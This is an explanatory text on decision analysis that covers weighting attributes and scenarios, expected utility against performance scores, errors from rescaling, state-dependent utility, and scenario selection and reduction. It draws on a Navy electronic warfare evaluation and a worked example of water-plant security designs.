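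The range therefore has to be settled first. An expert who would ideally want a sensor that can handle 25 targets might draw a curve from 0 to 25, even though the price ceiling limits the proposals to between 4 and 10. If the experts then redraw the curve for the narrower range, they also have to change the weight, or they may choose the wrong design.

Suppose Suite A can handle 10 targets and scores 50 for identification, while Suite B can handle 4 targets and scores 80. With a straight-line curve from 0 to 25, their capacities score 40 and 16. If capacity has a weight of 0.4 and identification 0.6, the totals are:

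- Suite A: 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 46
- Suite B: 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 80 = 54.4

If the experts redraw the curve to run from 4 to 10, Suite A's capacity scores 100 and Suite B's scores 0. With the old weights, Suite A then leads by 70 points to 48, which reverses the order even though neither suite has changed. The new range covers only 6 of the original 25 targets, so a rise from bottom to top is now worth 0.4 × 6/25 = 0.096 instead of 0.4. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives about 0.14 for capacity and 0.86 for identification, and Suite B leads again by 69 to 57.

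### The result and what remained unresolved

The Navy selected two of the six contractors to build prototypes. Considerations outside the model changed the ranking only slightly. The evaluation also led the Navy to replace the three most expensive suites with a single $1.4 million version.

Before relying on the scores, the analysts varied the weights and curves and found that small errors did little harm. They also entered existing equipment with a known record to check whether the model rated it sensibly. This test showed that the model gave sensors too little credit for detecting false alarms, so the analysts corrected it. Finally, they compared the model's results with a few simulation runs.

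Hays and colleagues claim that the method separated the proposals clearly, gave the same result from the same data, let outsiders follow the reasoning, and treated every kind of design fairly. The Navy could use it to explain to contractors where their proposals had been strong or weak, which supports the claim that outsiders could follow the reasoning. The claim about consistency is weaker than it sounds, because any formula gives the same result from the same inputs, and other experts might have supplied different curves and weights. As evidence of fairness, Hays and colleagues point out that the two finalists were quite different. This suggests that the model did not simply reward one type of technology, but two finalists are too few to rule out bias.

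They left two problems for further research: how to select scenarios, and when a simple combination rule is an adequate substitute for a complicated relationship. They thought most analysts used addition because it was the simplest rule, and tried others only as a last resort. This is a serious weakness, because they also reported that models of this kind are extremely sensitive to changes in the combination rules. Analysts cannot discover by varying the weights that they should have multiplied two elements instead of adding them.

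They also said that a final verdict on the method would have to wait until the Navy had experience with systems chosen this way. The U.S. Naval Institute's *U.S. Navy Electronic Warfare, Part 2* (1979) describes Raytheon's SLQ-32, then the Navy's latest equipment, as a "design-to-cost" suite, and it probably came out of this competition. *Electronic Warfare* (1993), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that the Navy had approved production of the SLQ-32 before correcting problems found in its first operational tests. This shows how far a system's performance can fall short of what its buyers expected. It would not show that the model chose wrongly, even if the SLQ-32 was the system it chose, since the rival designs might have had worse faults.

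### Why a performance score is not an expected utility

A score based on one predicted level of performance leaves out the other levels the design might reach. An effectiveness curve is also only a value function, so it may not reflect the evaluators' attitude to risk. Fischer and colleagues list the Navy's evaluation among several applications that involved risky decisions but used scales that did not explicitly account for risk.

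Suppose Suite C uses proven equipment and will certainly handle 6 targets. Suite D has a new processor and an even chance of handling 10 targets or 4, so its average is 7. On the experts' curve, handling 4 targets has an effectiveness of 30, 6 targets 60, 7 targets 75, and 10 targets 100.

If the experts score each suite at its average capacity, Suite D wins 75 to 60. Its average capacity is 7 targets, but it will actually handle either 10, for an effectiveness of 100, or 4, for an effectiveness of 30. These average 65, which is less than 75 because handling 10 targets instead of 7 adds only 25 points, while handling 4 instead of 7 loses 45.

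Suite D still leads by 65 to 60 in expected effectiveness, but it can lose that lead once the evaluators' attitude to risk is included. Suppose they find a guaranteed effectiveness of 60 as good as a 75 per cent chance of 100 with a 25 per cent chance of 0, and a guaranteed 30 as good as a 40 per cent chance of 100 with a 60 per cent chance of 0. The utilities of 60 and 30 are then 75 and 40. Suite D's expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, which is less than the utility of 75 for a guaranteed 60.

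| | Suite C | Suite D |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness at average capacity | 60 | 75 |
| Average effectiveness | 60 | 65 |
| Expected utility | 75 | 70 |

The cautious evaluators should therefore choose Suite C, although Suite D has the higher performance score. The two methods would agree if the performance of both suites were almost certain, or if the curve were a straight line and the evaluators were indifferent to risk. Fischer and colleagues accept that treating an uncertain decision as certain may sometimes save enough time and effort to justify the loss of precision. This shortcut is most dangerous when one contractor offers familiar equipment and another offers something new, which a design-to-cost competition encourages.

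Evaluators who already have performance scores can use gambles of this kind to convert them into utilities, but they have to convert each possible result before averaging. Converting Suite D's average of 65 would be a mistake, because the average doesn't show how widely the results vary.

Uncertainty can also make an additive rule misleading where it would otherwise seem harmless. Fischer and colleagues give the example of choosing sites for missile defences, where two of the concerns are how many people and how much farming capacity would survive a nuclear attack. One option offers an even chance that 80 per cent of both will survive or that 10 per cent of both will. The other offers an even chance of 80 per cent of the people and 10 per cent of the farming capacity, or the reverse. Each concern has the same probabilities under both options, so an additive utility function gives the options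 the same expected utility. But most policymakers would probably prefer the first, since the second guarantees either many survivors with little food or few survivors with plenty. Multiplying the two surviving fractions in each outcome, then averaging across outcomes, gives 0.325 for the first option and 0.08 for the second.

### Later criticism from engineering design

Abbas and Cadenbach (2018) argue in *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design* that engineers later used multi-attribute utility widely, and often badly. They support the theory, but their main complaint is that engineers assign utilities to attributes that matter only because they affect something else. For a company that wants to maximise profit, they suggest asking whether it would accept less profit in exchange for a better result on the attribute. If not, the attribute should be used to predict profit and should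 not have its own utility.

Most of the technical measures in the Navy's model would fail a similar test. The Navy would not accept a greater risk of losing a ship so that its sensor could measure radar pulses more accurately. Accuracy matters only if it helps the ship survive or complete its mission, and the Navy's weights were a rough substitute for a model of how it does so.

Abbas and Cadenbach use electrical power to show how scoring each part of a system separately can give the wrong answer. Power equals the square of the current multiplied by the resistance, so 2 amperes through 1 ohm and 1 ampere through 4 ohms both produce 4 watts. A company that cares only about power should be indifferent between them. But suppose an analyst draws separate utility curves for current and resistance and multiplies them. With the exponential curves Abbas and Cadenbach use, and equal coefficients,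 the result depends on the sum of current and resistance, which is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the company prefers the second. Abbas and Cadenbach recommend first modelling how the parts of a system produce the thing that people value, and then drawing a single utility curve for that thing.

They also object to treating a probability as an attribute, as engineers do when they give reliability a weight and a utility curve. The Navy included the probability that a decoy would be available, but whether this was a mistake depends on how it entered the calculation. If a decoy has a 0.9 chance of being available, scores 80 when it is, and contributes nothing when it isn't, its expected score is 0.9 × 80 = 72. Multiplying is correct here because it is equivalent to averaging over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the analysts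 treated availability as a score of 90 and averaged it with 80, they would get 85, which has no such justification.

Abbas and Cadenbach defend utility theory against other writers on engineering design, who had criticised it for requiring that preferences about one attribute be independent of the levels of the others. They reply that this restriction comes from the additive and multiplicative formulas, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow a utility function of any form. They also disagree with the engineer D. L. Thurston, who had written that the independence conditions concern people's preferences and not the physical object. The power example supports Abbas and Cadenbach, because the physics determines how much an extra ohm is worth at each level of current. Thurston's view is more plausible for attributes that people value separately, such as a product's safety and its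 profit.

Modelling the whole chain from equipment to outcome is more accurate if evaluators can afford it and know enough about how the system works. The Navy could not afford to simulate that much. Fischer and colleagues report that, in a similar evaluation of army radios, a multi-attribute model produced the same results as an elaborate simulation in a third of the time and at a tenth of the cost. This is encouraging, but we cannot tell from one case of agreement when the cheaper method will fail.

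Critics of multi-attribute utility also object that its weights are subjective. Barclay and colleagues concede that experts can get weights wrong, but reply that analysts can vary each weight to see whether the choice of design changes. Fischer and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment by Eils which suggests that precise weights may matter less than the critics fear. Twenty-four groups of four students judged ten applicants for credit cards. The groups that broke the problem into attributes came closer to the ratings of a bank's own statistical model than those that judged each applicant as a whole. Their ratings came even closer to the model's when the researcher replaced their weights with equal ones.

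## How are the scores from different scenarios combined into one?

For each design, evaluators multiply the score in each scenario by that scenario's probability, then add the results. Design 3 came first for the water plant under this rule. Simpler rules, such as counting the scenarios in which each design scores highest, can select a worse design.

### The formula

Let p(s) be the probability of scenario s, and let EU(d|s) be the expected utility of design d if that scenario occurs. The overall expected utility of the design is

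EU(d) = Σ p(s) × EU(d|s)

where Σ means "add up over all the scenarios". This follows from the law of total expectation: an overall average equals the average of the averages within separate cases, with each case weighted by its probability.

To derive it, start with every combination of a scenario and an outcome. If the company builds design d, the probability that scenario s occurs and leads to outcome o is p(s) × P(o|s,d), where P(o|s,d) is the probability of the outcome given the scenario and the design. Let u(o,s) be the utility of outcome o in scenario s. Then

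EU(d) = Σ over s and o of p(s) × P(o|s,d) × u(o,s)

Within one scenario, p(s) is the same for every outcome, so we can take it outside the sum over outcomes:

EU(d) = Σ over s of p(s) × [Σ over o of P(o|s,d) × u(o,s)]

The part in square brackets is EU(d|s), and substituting it gives the formula. Suppose Design 1's flood score of 90 comes from a 0.9 chance of utility 100 and a 0.1 chance of utility 0. Its flood term is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45, whether we average in one stage or two.

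The derivation requires the scenarios to be mutually exclusive and to cover all the possibilities. If the 0.3 for a break-in and the 0.2 for a cyberattack both included a 0.05 chance of both happening, the company would count that event twice. Suppose instead that the analysts had left out fire, which had a probability of 0.1. If the other three probabilities shrank in proportion when fire was added, Design 3's lead over Design 2 from those scenarios would fall from 3.5 points to 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15. Design 2 would then overtake Design 3 if it scored more than 31.5 points higher in a fire.

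The sum also depends on the common utility scale. The formula uses the same p(s) for every design, which is reasonable for floods but not always for intruders.

### The result for the water plant

Multiplying each score by its scenario's probability gives these figures:

| | Flood (0.5) | Break-in (0.3) | Cyberattack (0.2) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 45 | 12 | 5 | 62 |
| Design 2 | 25 | 21 | 17 | 63 |
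| Design 3 | 35 | 19.5 | 12 | 66.5 |

Design 3 has the highest expected utility because its gains over Designs 1 and 2 outweigh its losses when both are weighted by probability. Compared with Design 2, it scores 20 points higher in a flood, 5 lower in a break-in and 25 lower in a cyberattack. Weighted by probability, these differences give it an advantage of 10 − 1.5 − 5 = 3.5 points. Compared with Design 1, it scores 20 points lower in a flood but 25 higher in a break-in and 35 higher in a cyberattack, for a weighted advantage of 4.5 points.

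On the company's scale, building Design 3 is as good as a 66.5 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 33.5 per cent chance of the worst. Choosing Design 2 instead would be like reducing the chance of the best outcome by 3.5 percentage points.

### Counting wins and other shortcuts

A manager who distrusts the numbers might count how many scenarios each design wins. Design 2 comes first, with two out of three. But this method leaves out how likely each scenario is and how large each win is. Design 2 beats Design 3 by only 5 points in a break-in, yet that win counts as much as Design 1's 20-point win over Design 3 in a flood, which is more likely than a break-in.

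Planning only for the most probable scenario is no better. That scenario is a flood, so the company would choose Design 1, which has the lowest overall expected utility of the three.

Another shortcut is to rank the designs in each scenario and average the ranks. Design 1 ranks first, third and third. Design 2 ranks third, first and first, and Design 3 is always second. If the company weights these ranks by the scenario probabilities, all three designs have an average rank of exactly 2. The designs differ in how far apart their scores are in each scenario, but ranking discards that information.

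Equal weighting does use the sizes of the gaps between scores, but not the probabilities of the scenarios. The plain averages are 51.7 for Design 1, 68.3 for Design 2 and 65 for Design 3, so Design 2 comes first again. Equal weights might be reasonable if the company knew nothing about the probabilities, but it has them, and equal weighting would ignore them.

Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how finely the analysts divide up the threats. Suppose they replace the single flood scenario with several floods from different directions, and each design scores the same in all of them as it did in the original flood. The plain averages change as follows:

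| Number of flood scenarios | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| 3 | 67.0 | 61.0 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 59.2 | 67.5 |

Any of the three designs can come first, even though the threats and designs have not changed. Counting wins has the same fault, since Design 1 would win three scenarios out of five if the flood scenario were split into three. Weighting by probability avoids this because the floods share the original probability of 0.5 and together contribute as much as before.

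### How majority counting can go in a circle

Evaluators might compare designs two at a time and prefer whichever is better in more scenarios. For the water plant this again selects Design 2, which beats each of the others in two scenarios out of three. With other scores, the method may fail to produce any ranking at all. Consider three new designs, X, Y and Z:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
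|---|---|---|---|
| Design X | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Design Y | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Design Z | 20 | 80 | 50 |

X beats Y in scenarios 1 and 2, Y beats Z in scenarios 1 and 3, and Z beats X in scenarios 2 and 3. By number of scenarios won, each design therefore loses to one of the others. The evaluators choose Z if they compare X with Y first and then compare the winner with Z, but they choose X if they start with Y and Z.

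Adding up the probabilities of the scenarios each design wins, then choosing the design that will probably do better, can still produce a cycle. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, X has a 0.75 chance of doing better than Y, Y has a 0.65 chance of doing better than Z, and Z has a 0.6 chance of doing better than X. Overall expected utility can't produce a cycle, because it gives each design a single number, and numbers always have an order. With these probabilities, X scores 54.5, Z 48.5 and Y 47.

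The same circle can arise in elections, with voters in place of scenarios. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the best-known result about combining rankings, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. He set out five reasonable assumptions for any method of merging individuals' rankings into a group ranking, and proved that no method satisfies all five. Rankings, unlike utilities, do not record how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Ralph Keeney later proved that a weighted sum of utilities can satisfy similar assumptions. Setting the weights requires comparing one person's gains with another's, which is notoriously difficult. A company comparing scenarios has an easier task, as long as it has put the outcomes of every scenario on one scale.

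### The rescaling error

Evaluators sometimes lose that common scale without noticing, for example when they use a spreadsheet that rescales each scenario's column so that the worst design scores 0 and the best scores 100. This resembles the usual practice in multi-attribute models. Los Alamos, for instance, sets the worst level of each performance measure to 0 and the best to 1, but it then multiplies each by a scaling constant. Evaluators who rescale the scenarios and weight them by probability alone leave out the scaling constants.

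With the water plant's original probabilities, Design 3 would still win after rescaling. But suppose the probabilities of a flood, a break-in and a cyberattack are 0.37, 0.378 and 0.252. The correct calculation then puts Design 2 narrowly ahead, and rescaling reverses the order:

| | Flood, rescaled | Break-in, rescaled | Cyberattack, rescaled | Overall, original scores | Overall, rescaled scores |
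|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 54.72 | 37 |
| Design 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.38 | 63 |
| Design 3 | 50 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 65.59 | 64.7 |

The original scores cover a range of 40 points in a flood, 30 in a break-in and 60 in a cyberattack. Rescaling stretches all three ranges to 100, so a one-point difference in the original break-in scores counts for twice as much as before relative to one in the cyberattack scores. This has the same effect as keeping the original scores but changing the probability of a break-in from 0.378 to about 0.48 and that of a cyberattack from 0.252 to about 0.16.

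Rescaling also makes the comparison between two designs depend on which others are on the list. If the company drops Design 1, which is last by either method, and rescales again, the better of the two remaining designs in each scenario scores 100 and the other scores 0. A design's combined score is then the total probability, in percent, of the scenarios in which it is better. Design 2 gets 63 and Design 3 gets 37, which reverses their earlier order.

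### The correct weights for rescaled scores

Evaluators can use rescaled scores safely if they change the weights too. Let L(s) be the lowest score in scenario s and R(s) the range from the lowest score to the highest. The rescaled score is

v(d,s) = 100 × [EU(d|s) − L(s)] / R(s)

Rearranging this gives

EU(d|s) = L(s) + R(s) × v(d,s)/100

If we substitute this into the formula for overall expected utility, we get

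EU(d) = Σ p(s) × L(s) + (1/100) × Σ p(s) × R(s) × v(d,s)

The first sum is the same for every design, so their ranking depends only on the second sum, in which each rescaled score has a weight of p(s) × R(s). The correct weight for a scenario is therefore proportional to its probability multiplied by the range of utility within it.

Weights in any other proportion will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose one design is x rescaled points better than another in scenario s and y points worse in scenario t, and the two are equal elsewhere. They have the same overall expected utility exactly when p(s) × R(s) × x = p(t) × R(t) × y. If the weights for s and t were in a different ratio, the combined scores would be equal at a different ratio of x to y, so some pairs of designs would end up in the wrong order.

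In the example, the products are 0.37 × 40 = 14.8 for a flood, 0.378 × 30 = 11.34 for a break-in and 0.252 × 60 = 15.12 for a cyberattack. Dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.36, 0.27 and 0.37. With these weights, Design 2 scores 64.1 and Design 3 scores 62.2, which is the correct order. A cyberattack is the least probable scenario, but it has the largest weight because the choice of design makes the most difference there. If all the designs had the same score in a scenario, the range for that scenario would be zero and the company could leave it out of the comparison.

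### Probability weights and importance weights

Hays and colleagues report that the US Navy gave each scenario in its electronic warfare evaluation two weights, one for how probable the scenario was and one for how important it was to accomplish the mission in it. The analysts multiplied the two weights, scaled the products to add up to 1, and used them as weights to average the scores.

Whether this procedure is right depends on the scale of the scores. The Navy's scores were percentages of the maximum utility or effectiveness in each scenario, so a score of 100 in the open sea was not necessarily worth the same as 100 in an amphibious operation. An importance weight can correct for that if it measures how much utility the Navy would gain when a suite's score in the scenario rises from 0 to 100. It then plays the same role as R(s), and multiplying it by the scenario's probability gives the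 correct weight.

If the scores are already on a common scale, adding importance weights counts the stakes twice. Suppose a director of the water company says that a cyberattack deserves double weight because it could contaminate the water, while a flood would probably only interrupt the supply. The analysts double the 0.2 for a cyberattack to 0.4 and divide all three weights by their new total of 1.2, which gives 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33. Design 2 now scores higher than Design 3, by 66.7 to 65.4. But the utility scale already gives contamination a much lower score than an interruption. Doubling the weight has the same effect as raising the probability of a cyberattack from one in five to one in three, although nobody in the company believes an attack is that likely. With the original scores and probabilities, any importance weight above 1.7 for a cyberattack would change the choice from Design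 3 to Design 2.

Even when the scores need importance weights, asking how important a mission is may produce the wrong ones, as it can with attributes. Suppose success is worth 100 points of utility in Mission A and 40 in Mission B. Compared with the worst suite, the best possible suite would raise the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.85 in Mission A and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Mission B. It would therefore add 5 points in Mission A and 20 in Mission B. If the two scenarios are equally probable, Mission B should have four times as much weight, although an admiral who considered only the missions' importance would probably give Mission A more.

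It is safer to ask the evaluators to imagine that two scenarios are equally likely, and then ask whether they would rather have the best equipment in the first and the worst in the second, or the reverse. This makes them consider how much difference the equipment makes in each scenario, and it keeps their beliefs about the real probabilities out of the answer.

### State-dependent utility

If an evaluator says only that floods should have a large weight, we can't tell whether she thinks floods are likely or thinks a lot is at stake in them. This ambiguity is an old problem in decision theory. Utility is state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world (here, the scenario) in which it occurs. For example, losing the water supply for two days may be worse during a flood, because people also need clean water to wash out their houses.

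The formula allows for state-dependent utility, since u(o,s) can differ between scenarios. But state-dependent utility makes it difficult to infer a person's probabilities from her choices. The economist Jacques Drèze explains that an expected-utility calculation uses only the product of each state's probability and its utility scale, so observed decisions do not identify the two separately.

For example, one director of the water company might accept the probabilities and scores used so far. A second might think that the probability of a flood is only 0.2 and that of a cyberattack is 0.5, but also think that, compared with the first director's view, what happens in a flood matters 2.5 times as much and what happens in a cyberattack only 0.4 times as much.

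| Second director | Flood (0.2) | Break-in (0.3) | Cyberattack (0.5) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 225 | 40 | 10 | 62 |
| Design 2 | 125 | 70 | 34 | 63 |
| Design 3 | 175 | 65 | 24 | 66.5 |

Some scores exceed 100 only because they use the first director's units. The overall figures are the same as the first director's, and would also be the same for any other design. An observer could therefore watch both directors make thousands of choices between designs without discovering that they disagreed about the probability of a flood.

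According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025), choices that fit one set of probabilities fit any other set equally well, as long as the new set gives every state a positive probability and the utilities in each state are multiplied by its old probability divided by its new one. Adding a constant to all the utilities in one state also leaves the choices unchanged. If every outcome in a flood were 30 points worse, each design's expected utility would fall by 0.5 × 30 = 15 points, and the designs would stay in the same order.

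Savage's theorem has the same problem, because his probabilities are unique only if utility is assumed to be the same in every state. Tsakas illustrates this by modifying an example from letters between Savage and the mathematician Robert Aumann. Suppose a man is paralysed and his wife thinks his chance of recovery is 1/2. Because she loves him, extra money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered. She would be indifferent between receiving $100 if he recovers and $200 if he doesn't. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thought his chance of recovery was 2/3. In his reply to Aumann, Savage admitted that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

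If one person supplies both the probabilities and the utilities, and only wants to rank designs, the products of the two are all she needs. But organisations often take them from different people. Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities, and a water company might want a hydrologist's probabilities and its own directors' utilities.

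Suppose a hydrologist tells both directors that the probability of a flood is 0.2. The first director lowers her estimate from 0.5 and raises the other two in proportion, to 0.48 for a break-in and 0.32 for a cyberattack. Design 2 now beats Design 3 by 70.8 to 64.4 on her scores. The second director already put the probability at 0.2, so he still prefers Design 3. The company has to separate what each director believes from what each cares about to know how the hydrologist's figure should affect the decision.

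### Ways of separating beliefs from stakes

One solution is to ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. *Subjective Probabilities for State-Dependent Continuous Utility* (1987) summarises a proof by Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind (1983) that we can uniquely recover a person's real probabilities if we also know her preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities. Their proof covered outcomes that were lotteries over prizes, and the 1987 paper extends it to other outcomes, such as sums of money.

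For example, the two directors could each assume that a flood and a cyberattack are equally likely, and compare two improvements, one in a flood and one in a cyberattack, that the first director would score at 10 points each. The first director considers them equally good, while the second considers the flood improvement 2.5/0.4 = 6.25 times as good. In their real choices, both directors give the flood improvement 2.5 times as much weight as the cyberattack improvement. Dividing 2.5 by each director's ratio under equal likelihood gives the ratio of the probabilities that director assigns to a flood and a cyberattack. This is 2.5/1, or 0.5 to 0.2, for the first director and 2.5/6.25, or 0.2 to 0.5, for the second.

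Many economists are uneasy about this method because nobody can observe the hypothetical choices. Tsakas also calls such methods cumbersome to apply. In a paper on whether betting reveals beliefs, however, the philosopher Jean Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem needs preferences that extend beyond choices.

Drèze proposed a method that uses real choices, starting with his doctoral thesis in 1958. It relies on actions that change the probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that only a flood and a cyberattack are possible, and that the company can make a flood less likely by paying for a dam upstream. An insurance policy would raise its utility by g in a flood and by h in a cyberattack. If the policy adds the same expected utility whether or not the company builds the dam, then

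p × g + (1 − p) × h = q × g + (1 − q) × h

where p and q are the probabilities of a flood without and with the dam. This simplifies to (p − q) × (g − h) = 0. Since p and q differ, g and h must be equal. The analyst now has a gain that is worth the same in both scenarios and can use it as a common unit, after which the company's ordinary choices reveal its probabilities. To check that the policy adds the same amount in both cases, the analyst can offer two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of the dam with the policy or neither, and the second gives an even chance of the dam alone or the policy alone. A company that is indifferent between them must value the policy equally with and without the dam.

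With more scenarios, the analyst needs more ways to vary the probabilities. Drèze gives the example of a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores, who may meet no storm, a storm that causes minor damage, or a storm that breaks his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew would make a broken mast less likely but wouldn't change the chance of a storm. If he waited for the next day's weather forecast, he would learn more about the storm's path. His choices about the crew help put the two kinds of storm damage on a common scale, and his choices about waiting for the forecast connect that scale to a safe crossing.

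Drèze accepts that the conditions for a full separation are demanding and probably don't hold in many situations. His method also assumes that the action doesn't change how much the person values each outcome once the state is known. This may not be true of a company that would find a flood more embarrassing after paying for a dam. People also cannot influence every event. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that the literature was too pessimistic in holding that the problem could be solved only when the decision-maker could influence which state occurred.

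Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a proxy, which is connected with the event but in which the person has no further stake. In his example, the paralysed man is in a clinical trial, and his wife knows that he is equally likely to receive a new drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he received. An analyst can therefore offer her some bets on whether he received the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Money may be worth more to her if he recovers, but each bet compares payments within a single state, so the difference cancels out.

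Suppose the bets show that she would put the chance that he received the drug at 0.8 if he recovered and at 0.4 if he didn't. If r is her probability that he will recover, the overall chance of the drug must be

0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5

so r = 0.25. The analyst can also work out her belief about his recovery without the drug. She thinks the chance that he will recover and turn out to have had the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.1.

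The method fails if the proxy has no connection with the event, since the two conditional bets would then give the same answer. It also fails if the person cares about the proxy for its own sake, as the wife would if the drug had side effects. For a flood at the water plant, the proxy couldn't be whether the winter's rainfall will be above its long-run median, because the company's directors need rain to fill their reservoirs and would have a stake in the rainfall even if they knew whether the plant had flooded. The analyst could instead use something like a river gauge reading that gives no information about the company's reservoirs. An advantage of the method is that it works even if the event has already happened, as long as the person doesn't know the result, whereas nobody can influence a past event.

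Evaluators comparing designs can usually take the simpler approach of asking about probabilities and utilities separately. The gambles that decision analysts use to measure utility have stated probabilities. An analyst can therefore use them to compare two days without water in a flood with two days without water after a cyberattack, and the directors' answers need not depend on how likely they think either event is. These gambles are hypothetical too, since no one can really offer them to the directors. Anyone who rejects the method of Karni and his colleagues because it relies on imaginary choices would therefore also have to reject much of ordinary decision analysis.

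## Which scenarios should be used, and how probable is each?

The calculations for the water plant used three scenarios with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In practice, evaluators have to choose the scenarios and estimate their probabilities, and either step can change which design ranks best. But they don't always need exact probabilities, because the same design often stays best over a wide range of them.

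### A scenario stands for a class of futures

Analysts like to add details to a scenario to make it realistic, but each detail makes it less probable. Suppose the probability of a break-in is 0.3. If the scenario also specifies the month, the day of the week, the hour and which of four fences the intruders climb, and all the possibilities are equally likely, its probability is 0.3 × 1/12 × 1/7 × 1/24 × 1/4, or about 1 in 27,000. Nobody could write enough scenarios this detailed for their probabilities to add up to one. Hays and colleagues therefore treat a scenario as a set of general features that describes a whole class of possible futures. In this example, the scenario would be a break-in by any intruders at any place and time, with a probability of 0.3.

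Engineers may still need a detailed story, since they can't simulate a break-in without deciding where it starts. The story is a sample from the class, and the designs' scores in it are useful only if they are close to their averages for the class. If the intruders in the story climb the one fence that Design 2 protects especially well, Design 2 will score too high. Testing several stories from each class and averaging the results reduces this risk.

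Details can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977) notes that people tend to overestimate the probability that two things are both true, for example that a soldier can both do advanced computer programming and get a top security clearance. The probability of both can never be higher than the probability of either one.

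### Representing the future and separating the designs

Hays and colleagues argue that a set of scenarios should represent what the future may be like, because otherwise it tests the designs in situations they were not meant for. They also argue that it should reveal differences between the designs, because a scenario in which all of them do equally well doesn't help evaluators choose. These requirements conflict when the scenarios that separate the designs most are unusual.

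For example, suppose a quarter of the floods at the water plant are deep and the rest are shallow. The scores below average out to the flood scores used so far.

| | Shallow flood | Deep flood | All floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Design 1 | 95 | 75 | 90 |
| Design 2 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Design 3 | 85 | 25 | 70 |

The deep flood separates the designs better, with 55 points between the best and the worst, compared with 35 in a shallow flood. If the analysts use the deep flood as their only flood scenario and give it the full probability of 0.5, Design 1 comes first with 54.5, followed by Design 2 with 48 and Design 3 with 44. In the correct calculation, Design 3 comes first with 66.5.

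Giving the deep flood its own probability of 0.125 and leaving out shallow floods doesn't solve the problem. With the remaining probabilities rescaled to add to one, Design 2 has the highest expected utility at 64.8, followed by Design 3 at 55.4 and Design 1 at 42.2. Shallow floods distinguish less between the designs than deep ones do, but they are three times as common, so the company can't ignore them.

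Hays and colleagues propose a form of stratified sampling to meet both demands. Evaluators would first find the scenarios that discriminate most, then weight them by probability and importance. The weights stop a rare scenario from counting too much, but they can't make up for a common one that is missing. A pollster who stratifies a sample works in the opposite order, dividing the whole population into groups before choosing people from each. Evaluators would be safer if they also divided all the futures into classes first, then looked for informative scenarios within each class.

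Choosing scenarios to discriminate between proposals is also risky. If two proposals are about equally good, evaluators who keep looking for a scenario that separates them will eventually find one. Even a fair set of threats can exaggerate the importance of a difference, because it leaves out quiet periods, when the designs may be equally good. If they are, and the chance of any incident is one in ten, Design 3's lead over Design 2 shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.35, and the company may be less willing to pay extra for Design 3.

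### Cutting a long list to a short one

The US Navy began its electronic warfare evaluation with eight scenarios and kept four. Hays and colleagues give no rule for choosing which to keep. They say that selecting scenarios raises difficult questions of method, but that experience had made it dependable enough. The Navy's check against simulation runs would not show whether the four discarded scenarios mattered unless some of the runs covered them. For a theoretical discussion, Hays and colleagues refer readers to *The Use of Scenarios in the Evaluation of Complex Alternatives*, a paper by O'Connor and the psychologist Ward Edwards that was forthcoming in 1975.

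Mathematicians later developed systematic methods for problems with thousands of scenarios. In *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (2003), Jitka Dupačová, Nicole Gröwe-Kuska and Werner Römisch look for the shorter list that stays closest to the original. When they delete a scenario, they add its probability to that of the most similar remaining scenario, so the probabilities still add up to 1. They tested their methods on scenarios for electricity demand.

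Analysts can adapt the method to comparing designs by treating two scenarios as similar if the designs score similarly in them. Suppose the water company's analysts have rough estimates for four scenarios but time to study only three in detail.

| | River flood | Sewer flood | Break-in | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Design 1 | 93 | 83 | 40 | 25 |
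| Design 2 | 47 | 57 | 70 | 85 |
| Design 3 | 70 | 70 | 65 | 60 |

The distance between two scenarios is the sum of the differences between each design's scores in them. It is 10 + 10 + 0 = 20 for the two floods and 15 + 15 + 5 = 35 for the break-in and the cyberattack. To decide which scenario to delete, the analysts multiply each scenario's probability by its distance from the nearest one that would remain. The sewer flood has the smallest product, 0.15 × 20 = 3, compared with 7 or more for each of the others. The analysts therefore delete it and add its probability to the river flood's, which rises to 0.5.

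The deletion can also change the gap between any two designs by no more than the cost. Design 3 leads by 3.5 points on the full list, which is more than the cost, so it is certain to stay first. On the short list, Design 3 scores 66.5, Design 1 scores 63.5 and Design 2 scores 61.5. Designs 1 and 2 were only a point apart on the full list, which was close enough for the deletion to reverse their order.

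This procedure meets both demands reasonably well because it merges scenarios that don't help to tell the designs apart and keeps their total probability. Its weakness is that it depends on the rough scores. If the scores don't reflect that a sewer flood would ruin Design 3's pumps, the analysts will delete the scenario they most needed to study.

### How many scenarios are enough

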